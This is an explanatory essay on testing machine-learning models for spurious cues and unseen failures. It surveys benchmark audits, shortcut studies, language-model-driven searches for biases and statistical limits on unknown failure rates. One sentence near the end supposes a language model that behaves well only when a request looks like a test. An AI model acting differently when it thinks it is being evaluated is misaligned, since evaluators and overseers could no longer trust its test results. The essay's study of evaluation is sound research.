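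Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that the rising line disappears when their conditions hold. They used this result to audit existing benchmarks and found that most of the leading ones still showed the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also found it on three DomainBed datasets, PACS, Terra Incognita and VLCS (a collection of photographs from four sources). They found it again on two WILDS datasets, one of tumour slides and one of online comments, and on chest X-rays from five hospital systems. ColoredMNIST can meet the conditions, but only if the tester holds out the domain with reversed colours.

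Teney and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on familiar and shifted data moved in opposite directions on the tumour slides and on four of five other datasets. They compared a more varied set of models than earlier studies had. Their result fits the arithmetic, because a trade-off can't appear among models that all rely on a cue to the same degree. So whether a benchmark passes the audit can depend on whose models are tested.

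A misspecified benchmark can fail to test an incorrect association that is present in the training data. For example, a model may rely on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, but this does no harm on test films where nearly every patient with a collapsed lung already has a tube. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) leaves out such cases when it describes misspecified benchmarks as ones with no incorrect associations in the training data to do harm.

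### Failures hidden by the average

Models that do better on familiar data can do better on a shifted dataset overall but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. A program then searched for a group of examples on which the models that were best on familiar data tended to do worst. To check that the pattern wasn't specific to those models, the researchers measured it again on models not used in the search.

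The largest groups they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower were often a substantial part of the test set:

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest group with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
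| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The chest X-ray models classified films as normal or abnormal. The correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all the films from the new hospital system, but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. The selected films had a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, than the full set. Someone who chose a model by its overall score could therefore have picked one that was worse for those patients.

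A search through so many examples is bound to find some odd groups, so the result has to be checked against controls. Random groups of the same size still showed the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect hadn't just collected the hardest cases. The negative correlation also remained, though weaker, when the researchers searched with one family of model designs and checked with another. These results are good evidence that the averages hide a systematic pattern.

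Poor results on these benchmarks are weaker evidence that a model relies on a spurious cue. Hospitals may apply a label such as "no finding" differently. A model that learned its training hospitals' conventions well would then do worse on films that a new hospital labels by other rules, even if it used no spurious cue. The control for difficult examples doesn't rule out this explanation.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce a falling line. This could happen if a model fits the mislabelled examples by using irrelevant details, which then cause errors on new data. Spurious cues can produce a falling line too, so the line alone doesn't identify the cause. Sanyal and colleagues also found that more data doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse.

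Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues could describe the selected X-rays because they had records of the patients' sex, race and diagnoses. Most of the other datasets lack such records. The researchers had language and vision models describe what set the selected pictures apart, and got suggestions such as frost, motion blur and extreme weather, but the results were inconsistent. OODSelect found these groups without a guess about a cue, but explaining them still requires one, and the researchers warn that some of the relevant features may be invisible to people.

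### Shortcuts that carry over in question answering

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked generic tests against cues they already knew about. They studied models that find the answer to a question in a passage of text, all trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. One known shortcut is to choose a phrase near words that also appear in the question, whether or not the phrase answers it.

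For each of five shortcuts, the researchers split SQuAD's held-out questions into those that the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and measured how much worse each model did on the second group. This gave them a ranking of the models by their reliance on shortcuts. They compared it with rankings by accuracy on five other datasets, and on SQuAD itself. An agreement of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. The researchers also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its average drop in accuracy when the shortcuts didn't work:

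| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking | Drop for a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Performance on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions predicted a model's reliance on shortcuts much less well than performance on more SQuAD questions. A developer who used NewsQA or NaturalQuestions to choose the most robust model could have picked one that relied on shortcuts 23 per cent more than the best available.

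The last column suggests why. Models learned shortcuts from all of these datasets, so the shortcuts must often give the right answer there too. A model can then keep its score by relying on them, as it can when a marker is in the same place at a new hospital. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on TriviaQA relied heavily on shortcuts, and TriviaQA was still the best dataset for detecting them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affected the rankings.

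The researchers needed a list of named shortcuts to find out which generic tests worked. They started with seven from earlier research, five of which mattered for most of their models. If the models also used a shortcut that nobody had described, we can't tell from the study which dataset would expose it.

### Benchmarks that disagree

If benchmarks all measured the same general robustness, they should rank training methods in mostly the same order. Bell and colleagues found contrary rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++, and they report similar disagreements on WILDS. Scores near the top of the scale do not explain the contrary rankings, because the average score for the worst group was 78.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 37.8 per cent on NICO++, with about the same spread between methods on each.

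Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations. A model trained in the ordinary way should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark's results should agree most with those of benchmarks where the spurious cue causes similar difficulty. To check the last requirement, they made a copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds in place of water and land. By their measure, the cue caused exactly as much difficulty in the copy as in the original. MNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, met the first two requirements but not the last. They advise picking the benchmark most like the problem at hand. To do that, a developer needs labels for the suspected cue in both the benchmark and their own data, and the measure becomes less reliable when those labels are inaccurate.

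*OoD-Bench* (2022) offers one explanation for such disagreements. It distinguishes shifts that introduce unfamiliar features, such as a new style of drawing, from shifts that change how familiar features correlate with the labels. Methods that did well on one kind of benchmark had limited success on the other. Only the second kind is sure to involve spurious cues directly.

The choice of shift still affects conclusions in current research. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examines probes, which are small models that predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is right. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, one method scored 0.58 on short answers from familiar data, 0.59 after training on a range of other datasets, and −0.14 after training on just one other dataset for the same task. A researcher could call this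 method robust or fragile depending on which test they ran. Of the earlier papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54 per cent tried only one type of shift, and no two used the same combination of datasets.

### What a high score is worth

A varied set of tests can break many links at once, including ones nobody has thought of. When a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has to recognise sketches, it loses most of the colour, texture and background. A model that depended on any of these would probably do badly, and the tester wouldn't need to list them beforehand. This is an advantage over a targeted test such as HANS. PACS includes this very test and still shows accuracy on the line, but as the arithmetic above shows, that doesn't prove the shift to sketches left every cue intact.

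Training on larger and more diverse data has helped too. In the study by Taori and colleagues, it was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts. The benefit was small on ImageNet-V2, where the best model's accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted from its ordinary score. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one model scored 29.1 points above the prediction. Ordinary training is less likely to produce a model that relies on a cue if the data contains enough cases in which that cue gives the wrong answer. When researchers added a domain with mostly reversed colours to the training data for ColoredMNIST, the worst score came much closer to the typical one.

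But adding data makes a model less reliant on a cue only if the new data weakens the link between the cue and the label. One model that Taori and colleagues tested was trained on 300 times as much data as the standard models and was no more robust. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, pooling X-rays from two hospitals even created a new cue.

A high score on a varied benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model will cope with similar changes, and some evidence that it doesn't rely on cues those changes would have broken. It is no evidence about a cue whose link to the label survived every change. Reporting only an average score can also hide a failure at one site. If the marker model were tested at six hospitals like West and one like East, its average would be 84 per cent, which looks like a mild decline, even though its score at East would be an alarming 50 per cent.

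Whether a benchmark is well specified depends on the cue, so nobody can check this directly for a cue they haven't thought of. Looking for accuracy on the line is a partial substitute, because a tester can train many varied models and plot their scores without naming a cue. A falling line is a reason to investigate, but a rising line establishes very little, since it can appear when the benchmark left a cue intact or when all the models use a cue equally.

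Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also recommend looking for natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change how the data arises. This requires only a vague hypothesis that the event disturbed some of the old correlations. During a pandemic, a hospital might X-ray more patients in bed with portable machines, which would break a cue that depended on how patients stood. But its technicians might still put the marker where they always had, so that cue would remain.

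## Can a search over many possible cues replace a guess?

A search over many possible cues can replace a guess about one cue, but the tester still has to decide what kinds of cue to include, because a search with no restrictions is useless. That decision assumes much less than naming a specific cue, and language models have made the search easy by writing the candidates.

### A search with no hypothesis

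Suppose a tester looks for the group of cases on which a model does worst, and allows any set of cases to count as a group. If the model's error rate is e and the group has to make up a share a of the data, the highest error rate the tester can find is

min(1, e/a).

To find the group of a given size with the highest error rate, the tester puts in as many of the model's mistakes as possible. If there are enough mistakes to fill the group, the model is wrong on all of it. Otherwise, all the mistakes go in and make up e/a of the group, where e is the model's overall error rate and a is the group's share of the films. A model that is wrong on 5 per cent of films therefore has a group containing 5 per cent of the films on which it is always wrong, and a group containing 20 per cent on which it is wrong a quarter of the time. The same figures hold for every model with that error rate, whatever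 features it uses. The marker model and the lung model are both wrong on 10 per cent of the films from North and South, so this search can't tell them apart.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, make the same point about fairness, that anyone could accuse an imperfect model of being unfair to exactly the people it misclassified. A list of past mistakes also can't be used to tell whether the next patient belongs to the group. The group needs a description that applies to new cases, such as "healthy patients whose marker is on the left". This group makes up 5 per cent of the films from North and South. The marker model is wrong on all of the group's films and the lung model on a tenth of them, so the search can now separate the two models. But it can find the group only if the data include the marker's position.

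### What a longer list costs

The more groups a tester checks, the more likely it is that one of them will look bad by chance. The remedy is to collect more cases, and surprisingly few are needed. With k groups, the chance that at least one estimate is off by δ or more is at most k times Hoeffding's limit for a single group of N cases, 2exp(−2Nδ²). Statisticians call this the union bound. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

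N = ln(40k) / (2δ²).

To estimate every group's error to within five percentage points, a tester would need:

| Candidate groups | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 |

One film can count towards many groups, so a million candidates need less than five times as much data as a single guess.

Rare groups are a bigger problem. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the films, a tester with a thousand candidate cues needs about 212,000 films to get 2,120 from that group, which is more than Zech and colleagues collected from three hospital systems. For a group ten times rarer, the tester needs over two million. However much data the tester has, the search will miss a cue that isn't on the list and doesn't roughly coincide with a listed one.

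### Combinations of attributes

Testing a list of attributes one at a time can miss a failure that depends on two of them. Kearns and colleagues imagine a model that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the model accepts half of each race and half of each gender. Someone who checked race and gender separately would think it fair, although it rejects every black woman. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in later experiments, common methods of making models fair often passed the test for single attributes but failed it for combinations.

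With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d possible combinations to check. For 100 attributes, that is about 10^30. By the formula above, about 14,600 cases per group would be enough to estimate the error in all of them, but checking the groups one by one would take too much computing time. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory, roughly finding a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance. Under standard assumptions, no fast method is guaranteed to solve this problem in every case, even when the groups are plain combinations of attributes.

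In practice, ordinary learning methods often find such rules. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes in a dataset on crime in American communities. Anyone can verify a group found this way by measuring the model's errors on it, but if the method finds nothing, it may have missed a group.

Their measure also gives small groups little weight, because it multiplies the gap between a group and the whole population by the group's share of the population. A gap of 50 points in a group of 1 per cent counts the same as a gap of one point in half the population. This weighting makes sense statistically, but an audit that uses it can pass a model that fails badly on a rare kind of patient.

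Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, applied a similar approach to training. Their method produces a model whose predicted probabilities are accurate for every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection. They considered an auditor who finds, once the outcomes are known, a group that did better than the model had predicted. The model may have failed to account for something about these people, or they may just have been lucky. They therefore require accuracy only for groups that a computation of limited complexity could have picked out from the data beforehand. By their simplest bound, which they improve on, squaring the number of groups only doubles the data needed, while halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the amount by 64. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

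Both approaches can use only the features recorded in the data. A hospital's database may include a patient's age, sex and ward but not the position of a metal token. An audit of every combination of age, sex and ward would then find the token only to the extent that one of those combinations correlated with its position.

### Grouping a model's mistakes

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early tools for finding a model's weak spots searched through recorded categories, so somebody had to have specified the right ones in advance. Later methods tried to avoid this requirement. They represent each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and then look for clusters of similar images that the model gets wrong. The tester doesn't need a hypothesis until the last step, when a person looks at each cluster and tries to say what its images have in common.

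The problem of the unrestricted search can return here. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that is 90 per cent accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A method designed to return mistakes might select only the 10 per cent that the model got wrong. Someone who saw that the model had an accuracy of zero on these photographs would conclude that it can't handle zebras with people. That conclusion would be wrong, because the selected photographs aren't a fair sample of all those showing zebras with people.

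Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw such wrong conclusions. They took a model that detects objects in everyday photographs and used two leading methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group its mistakes. For comparison, they also made groups of mistakes chosen at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then found photographs matching each description and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual for that object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

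| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. Students' descriptions were no more reliable when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all the groups from the two methods. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. So the methods can suggest hypotheses, but somebody has to test each one on cases chosen without regard to the model's mistakes.

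These figures are several years old, and newer methods rely more on language models. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a shift towards first labelling images with attributes, by hand or with a model that reads images, and then grouping them. It notes that such searches are still limited to the images in the dataset. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced the human labour instead. When looking for errors in toxic comment detection, they needed only 2 to 10 per cent of the group labels to recover several groups that people had already defined.

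Measuring how many weak spots these methods miss is harder. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weak spots, so Plumb and colleagues created artificial images of simple shapes and trained models to fail on chosen combinations. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that people can describe a weak spot broadly or narrowly, so the share a method finds depends on what counts as a match. Earlier work therefore mostly measured whether the cases a method returned belonged to a known weak spot.

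### Asking a language model for candidates

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole process, from proposing cues to testing them. They studied seven language models that made yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They looked for factors that changed a decision without appearing as a reason in the model's written reasoning.

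For each task, the researchers sorted the applications into ten clusters by similarity and took three from each. Another language model, which never saw the tested models' decisions, read these 30 applications. It listed concepts that might influence a decision and wrote instructions for adding each one to an application and for removing it. A different model followed the instructions to write two versions of each application, for instance one with fluent Spanish and one without. The researchers discarded duplicate concepts and those whose two versions seemed to differ in other ways, which left 321 of the 647 concepts across the three tasks.

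The tested models then judged both versions. If a model accepted only the Spanish version in 70 of 1,000 pairs and only the other version in 30, the effect would be 4 percentage points. To correct for testing many concepts, the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts. They began with about 200 applications and doubled the number at each stage, dropping concepts that were unlikely to reach significance. They also dropped any concept that a model cited in more than 30 per cent of the relevant responses.

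They found 52 effects of between 1.5 and 6.0 points. Most concerned gender or race, and these favoured women and minorities. Earlier researchers had already found such effects by hand in the hiring task. But the search also found three cues that the manual work had not covered:

| Cue | Task | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B +4.0 points |
| Correct English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B +3.5, Gemma 3 27B +4.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash +2.1 |
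| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B +3.3, Gemma 3 27B +4.4 |

In one case, an applicant with a good income and credit score asked for $73,937 to pay for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B rejected the request when it was written casually and approved it when it was written formally. A bank's tester might well not have thought to vary the formality.

Testing a long list of candidates made each test less sensitive, because the significance threshold had to be stricter. The researchers calculated that with 1,600 pairs, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 3.1 points at the ordinary threshold and 4.6 points at 0.001, a typical threshold after correction. Results also varied between runs. In five runs on the loan task with one model, the search found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

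The researchers checked their method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. This shows that the tests work once a cue is on the list. It can't show how often the search misses a cue, because the researchers chose the planted biases from concepts the search had already proposed. They acknowledge that a bias will go untested if the language model that proposes concepts doesn't propose it.

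They were looking for factors the model did not mention, so they also excluded some large effects. When they tested the English cue on the hiring task, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any effect they reported. They excluded it because the model cited it in 79 per cent of its responses. A tester looking for spurious cues would have to drop this filter, since a model can openly rely on an irrelevant feature.

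A cue's name may also describe it only roughly. In a follow-up with four models, adding fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models responded partly to ethnic associations, not only to an extra language. The evidence is tentative because it comes from 200 applications per language and none of these effects passed the full procedure.

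Arcuschin and colleagues edited one concept at a time and counted only changed decisions, an approach that can also miss cues that back one another up, as in Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs. They could have tested concepts in pairs, but the 152 concepts for the loan task make 11,476 pairs. Testing every pair on two versions of each of the 2,500 applications would take about 57 million responses from every model.

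### Candidates written as code

*UNMASK* first looks for patterns in the data, then checks whether a model has learned them. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a test of whether two sentences share more than two words. The code can then run on every example, so nobody has to label them by hand.

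On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs behind HANS, GPT-4o generated 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The researchers kept those that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another, then selected the best ten.

A pattern can predict the label without the model relying on it, so two further tests check whether the model does. The first, a screening test, uses existing examples in which the pattern points to the wrong answer, such as sentence pairs that share many words but are not entailments. A pattern passes if the model gives the suggested answer more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both models tested, BERT and RoBERTa. But sentences with many shared words may also be confusing for other reasons, so in the second test GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct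 answer the same. The researchers then measure how far the model's probability for the suggested answer falls.

These are five of the ten results:

| Pattern | Suggested answer | Average fall for BERT | Reliance confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 15.0 points | Both models |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 11.1 points | Both models |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 7.9 points | Both models |
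| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 6.7 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 7.4 points | Neither model |

In all, the edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. An edit often removed several patterns at once, so each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

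The last pattern had the strongest link with its label in the whole set, and *UNMASK* takes its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The claim is true in general, but this case supports it only weakly. The average fall was about as large as for negation. With only 27 usable examples, the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the pattern may have failed only because it was too rare to test.

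*UNMASK* also tested its search on a second task, detecting toxic comments, where existing labels give a rough check on how much the search misses. The dataset's creators had labelled mentions of eight identities, such as Muslim or black, because models tend to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Without using those labels, the search found six of the eight but missed "male" and "female". It also found that both models relied on words like "idiot" and "stupid", with a fall of about 67 points when an edit removed them. *UNMASK* lists these words among the spurious features, but an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

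### Is a machine's hypothesis still a presupposition?

When a language model proposes "formal tone" and a program tests it, the test still depends on a hypothesis chosen in advance, just as HANS does, even though a machine wrote it. But nobody needs to find that cue plausible beforehand. A full run of *UNMASK*, including the edits, cost less than ten dollars. At that price, most guesses can be wrong, so having a list long enough to include the cue the tested model uses matters more than having insight into that model.

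In both studies, the language model that proposed the cues saw only examples of the task and none of the tested model's answers. Its guesses therefore came from those examples and from whatever it had learned about people, language and earlier research. The explanationist would need to show that the guesses came from an explanation of how the tested model works, and in these studies they did not.

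People also shaped the list through their instructions. Arcuschin and colleagues asked for factors that "should not influence the task's output" and gave protected attributes as an example, so gender and race were likely to come up. The instructions in *UNMASK* mention word overlap and length ratios as things the code might measure, and word overlap and sentence length were two of the three known kinds of shortcut it rediscovered. Researchers have discussed the shortcuts in MNLI for years, so GPT-4o's training data probably covered them too. Rediscovering these shortcuts is therefore weaker evidence than finding a new cue would be.

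Even a very long list of cues is limited by the language used to write them. *UNMASK* compared its search with one that ranks single words by how strongly they are associated with toxicity. The ten top-ranked words were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight identities. Code can also express lengths and combinations of words, but according to *UNMASK*, code can't capture a shortcut that depends on topic or style. According to *CASPER* (2026), Domino takes its descriptions of image groups from a supplied collection of phrases, so it can't describe a group that no phrase fits.

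This makes it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing. *UNMASK* also looked for patterns that distinguish preferred from rejected chatbot answers. In one set, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significantly linked to people's preferences. The set may have had no superficial pattern, or it may have had one that a line of code couldn't express.

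Repeating the search with a different language model helps only if the two models miss different patterns. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with an openly available model, it proposed nine of the same ten patterns. This suggests the method is consistent, but two models trained on much the same text may also miss the same patterns.

Vocabulary probably limits the search more for X-rays than for text. A language model asked about chest films could easily suggest markers, tubes and the patient's posture, because radiologists write about them. But the marker was only one of many signs of which hospital a film came from in the data that Zech and colleagues studied. If the cue is a slight difference in how a scanner renders grey, a tester might cover it by listing "image processing" and trying many settings, as Zhang, Griner and colleagues did with contrast and sharpness. Otherwise, the tester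 would have to look for candidates in the model's internal activity instead of in a list of words.

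## What can a clean test record say about failures nobody has thought of?

A clean test record can put an upper limit on how often unknown kinds of failure will occur, as long as the model meets the same mix of cases in use as in testing. The tester doesn't have to list any cues to get this limit, so the limit also covers failures caused by cues that no person or language model would propose. If the mix changes, the limit no longer holds, and a cue that rarely mattered can become a common cause of errors.

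### Counting failures without naming them

Suppose a hospital is worried that a model might make dangerous errors, such as clearing a patient who needs immediate treatment. A radiologist checks the model's answers on 1,000 films, drawn at random from those it will be used on, and finds none. If the rate of such errors were p, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)^1000. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit for n clean cases is about 3/n.

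The reason for an error makes no difference to this calculation. But 0.3 per cent of 100,000 films a year is 300 dangerous errors, and lowering the limit to one a year would take 300,000 clean films. The limit also applies only to the average error rate across all films. If one film in a thousand shows some rare condition, a random sample of 1,000 will include no such film 37 per cent of the time, and the model could be wrong on every film that shows the condition.

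Most test records contain some errors. Suppose the radiologist finds 80 errors in the 1,000 films and sorts them by what seems to have gone wrong. Two familiar problems account for 68, and each of the other 12 is the only one of its kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next film will produce a new kind of error is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of films, here 12/1,000 or 1.2 per cent. The reasoning is that any film in the record can be taken out and treated as the next one. It would produce a new kind of error only if it had an error of a kind found in no other film, which is true of 12 of the 1,000.

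*STADS* (2018) applied this method to software testing, counting a program's different behaviours instead of kinds of error. The estimate is then useful even if no test has failed. Suppose 30 behaviours each appeared once in 10,000 randomly generated inputs. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is about 0.3 per cent. A first error would be a new behaviour, so its chance can't be much higher than that. This limit covers only errors that the input generator could trigger.

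The estimate depends on how the radiologist sorts errors into kinds, which requires some interpretation. If she put all 12 unusual errors under "poor image quality", no kind would have appeared just once, and the estimate would be zero. If she treated all 80 errors as different kinds, the estimate would be 8 per cent, the same as the overall error rate.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) give an example of how much the division matters. They studied wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing, and counted the conditions in the data instead of errors. One dataset had 14 activities, which became 44 conditions when they distinguished the angle of the sensor and 78 when they also distinguished the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in conditions with fewer than five examples. A model wouldn't necessarily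 fail 95 per cent of the time, since it may generalise to a rare combination from similar ones.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a more practical approach, which is to count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it. The developer doesn't need a theory of what caused the failure, but does need to know what each fix covers.

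### Stopping when the record looks good

A developer who recalculates the limit after every test, and stops when it looks low enough, has many chances to stop when it is low by luck. This makes a limit designed for a fixed number of cases less trustworthy than it appears. Li and colleagues solve this with a method based on an imaginary gambler, who bets before each case that it won't produce a new kind of failure.

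Let u be the highest chance of a new kind of failure that the developer will accept. In the simplest version, a case without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + u, and a case with one multiplies it by u. If the real chance is u or higher, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is then at most 5 per cent. So if the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the developer can stop testing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a new failure is below u.

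With u at 1 per cent, this takes 302 cases in a row without a new failure, only two more than the rule of three requires. The full method mixes bets of different sizes so that one new failure doesn't ruin the gambler. It also adds gamblers as testing continues, because the chance of a new failure falls as developers discover more failures. On records of coding agents at work, the method gave tighter limits than a simple Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking.

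### When the mix of cases changes

The hospital's test of 1,000 films found no dangerous errors. If 10 per cent of next year's films come from a new scanner, that record limits the rate of dangerous errors to 0.3 per cent on the other films, but the model could be wrong on every film from the new scanner. The limit for the whole year is therefore 10 + 0.9 × 0.3, or about 10.3 per cent.

The hospital can do this calculation without naming a cue, but it has to know how many of the films will be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues likewise extend their method to test tasks that differ from those in use, provided the developer knows how they differ. If nobody knows that the scanner will change, or that the change could matter, the hospital will keep using the 0.3 per cent limit after it no longer applies.

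### Models that agree until conditions change

Good results on familiar data leave open what a model will do on unfamiliar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. They trained the image model ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that settles arbitrary choices such as the model's starting values. They then tested the 50 models on ordinary photographs and on severely corrupted ones:

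| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

Small differences in accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which models would do better on the corrupted ones. Larger models, which were first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, also differed more on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones.

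D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in ten models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on photographs from the four types included in it. Two of the models gave almost equally accurate probabilities for those four types, but not for the fifth.

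This suggests a test in which a developer trains several models in the same way, runs them on new films without labels, and looks for films on which they disagree. The developer would not have to name a cue, but would learn only about cues that some models use and others don't. If all the models had learned to use the marker, they would agree at East and be wrong about half the patients there. The ImageNet results suggest that the test could miss large failures, because pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points and the spread between models was small by comparison.

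Two models can also give the same answers on every test in a finite suite and still rely on different features. Suppose that one training film in 10,000 shows the rail of a hospital bed, and that all the patients in those films have pneumonia. Model A uses only the lungs. Model B outputs "pneumonia" whenever it detects a rail, and otherwise gives the same output as A. If the testers take 3,000 films at random from the same source, there is a 74 per cent chance that none shows a rail. In that case, A and B will give the same answers on all 3,000. Their answers will still match after the testers move the marker, blur the films or insert signs of disease, because none of these edits adds a rail.

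The rule of three also applies to the comparison of A and B. The testers found no disagreements in 3,000 films, so they can correctly conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the models differ on fewer than 0.1 per cent of films from that source. The hospital then opens a ward where a fifth of the films show a rail, and half the patients in those films are healthy. The models disagree on about 10 per cent of the ward's films.

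Adding films with rails to the suite would separate A from B, but not from a third model that differed from A only when some other untested object was present. With language models, the untested cue could also be a sign of the test itself. A model that behaved well only when a request looked like a test could pass any number of tests that looked that way.

### Cues learned from a handful of examples

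Ordinary training might produce model B even though so few films show a rail. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, found that neural networks can learn a cue from very few examples. Each of their three image datasets had at least 50,000 training images in ten classes. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, trained a network, and then added the same pattern to test images. They measured the share of test images for which the pattern raised the network's probability for that class by more than ten percentage points.

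When the pattern was strong random noise spread over the whole image, three training examples were enough to raise this share significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On CIFAR10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, it stayed between 87.6 and 89.3 per cent regardless of how many images had the pattern.

Noise over a whole image is an unusually easy cue, and small patterns in one place generally had less effect. A shift of ten points may also leave the model's answer unchanged. When Yang and colleagues added a pattern to test images of the other classes, accuracy began to fall more clearly at about 10 to 100 training examples.

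They also tried natural cues, such as an autumn setting that appeared in training only with aeroplanes, and checked whether the network then mistook other things in autumn for aeroplanes. Ten training images had a significant effect in five of nine trials. So networks don't always learn rare cues, but they learn them often enough that model B is a realistic worry. Adding noise to the training images and penalising large weights both reduced the effect without removing it.

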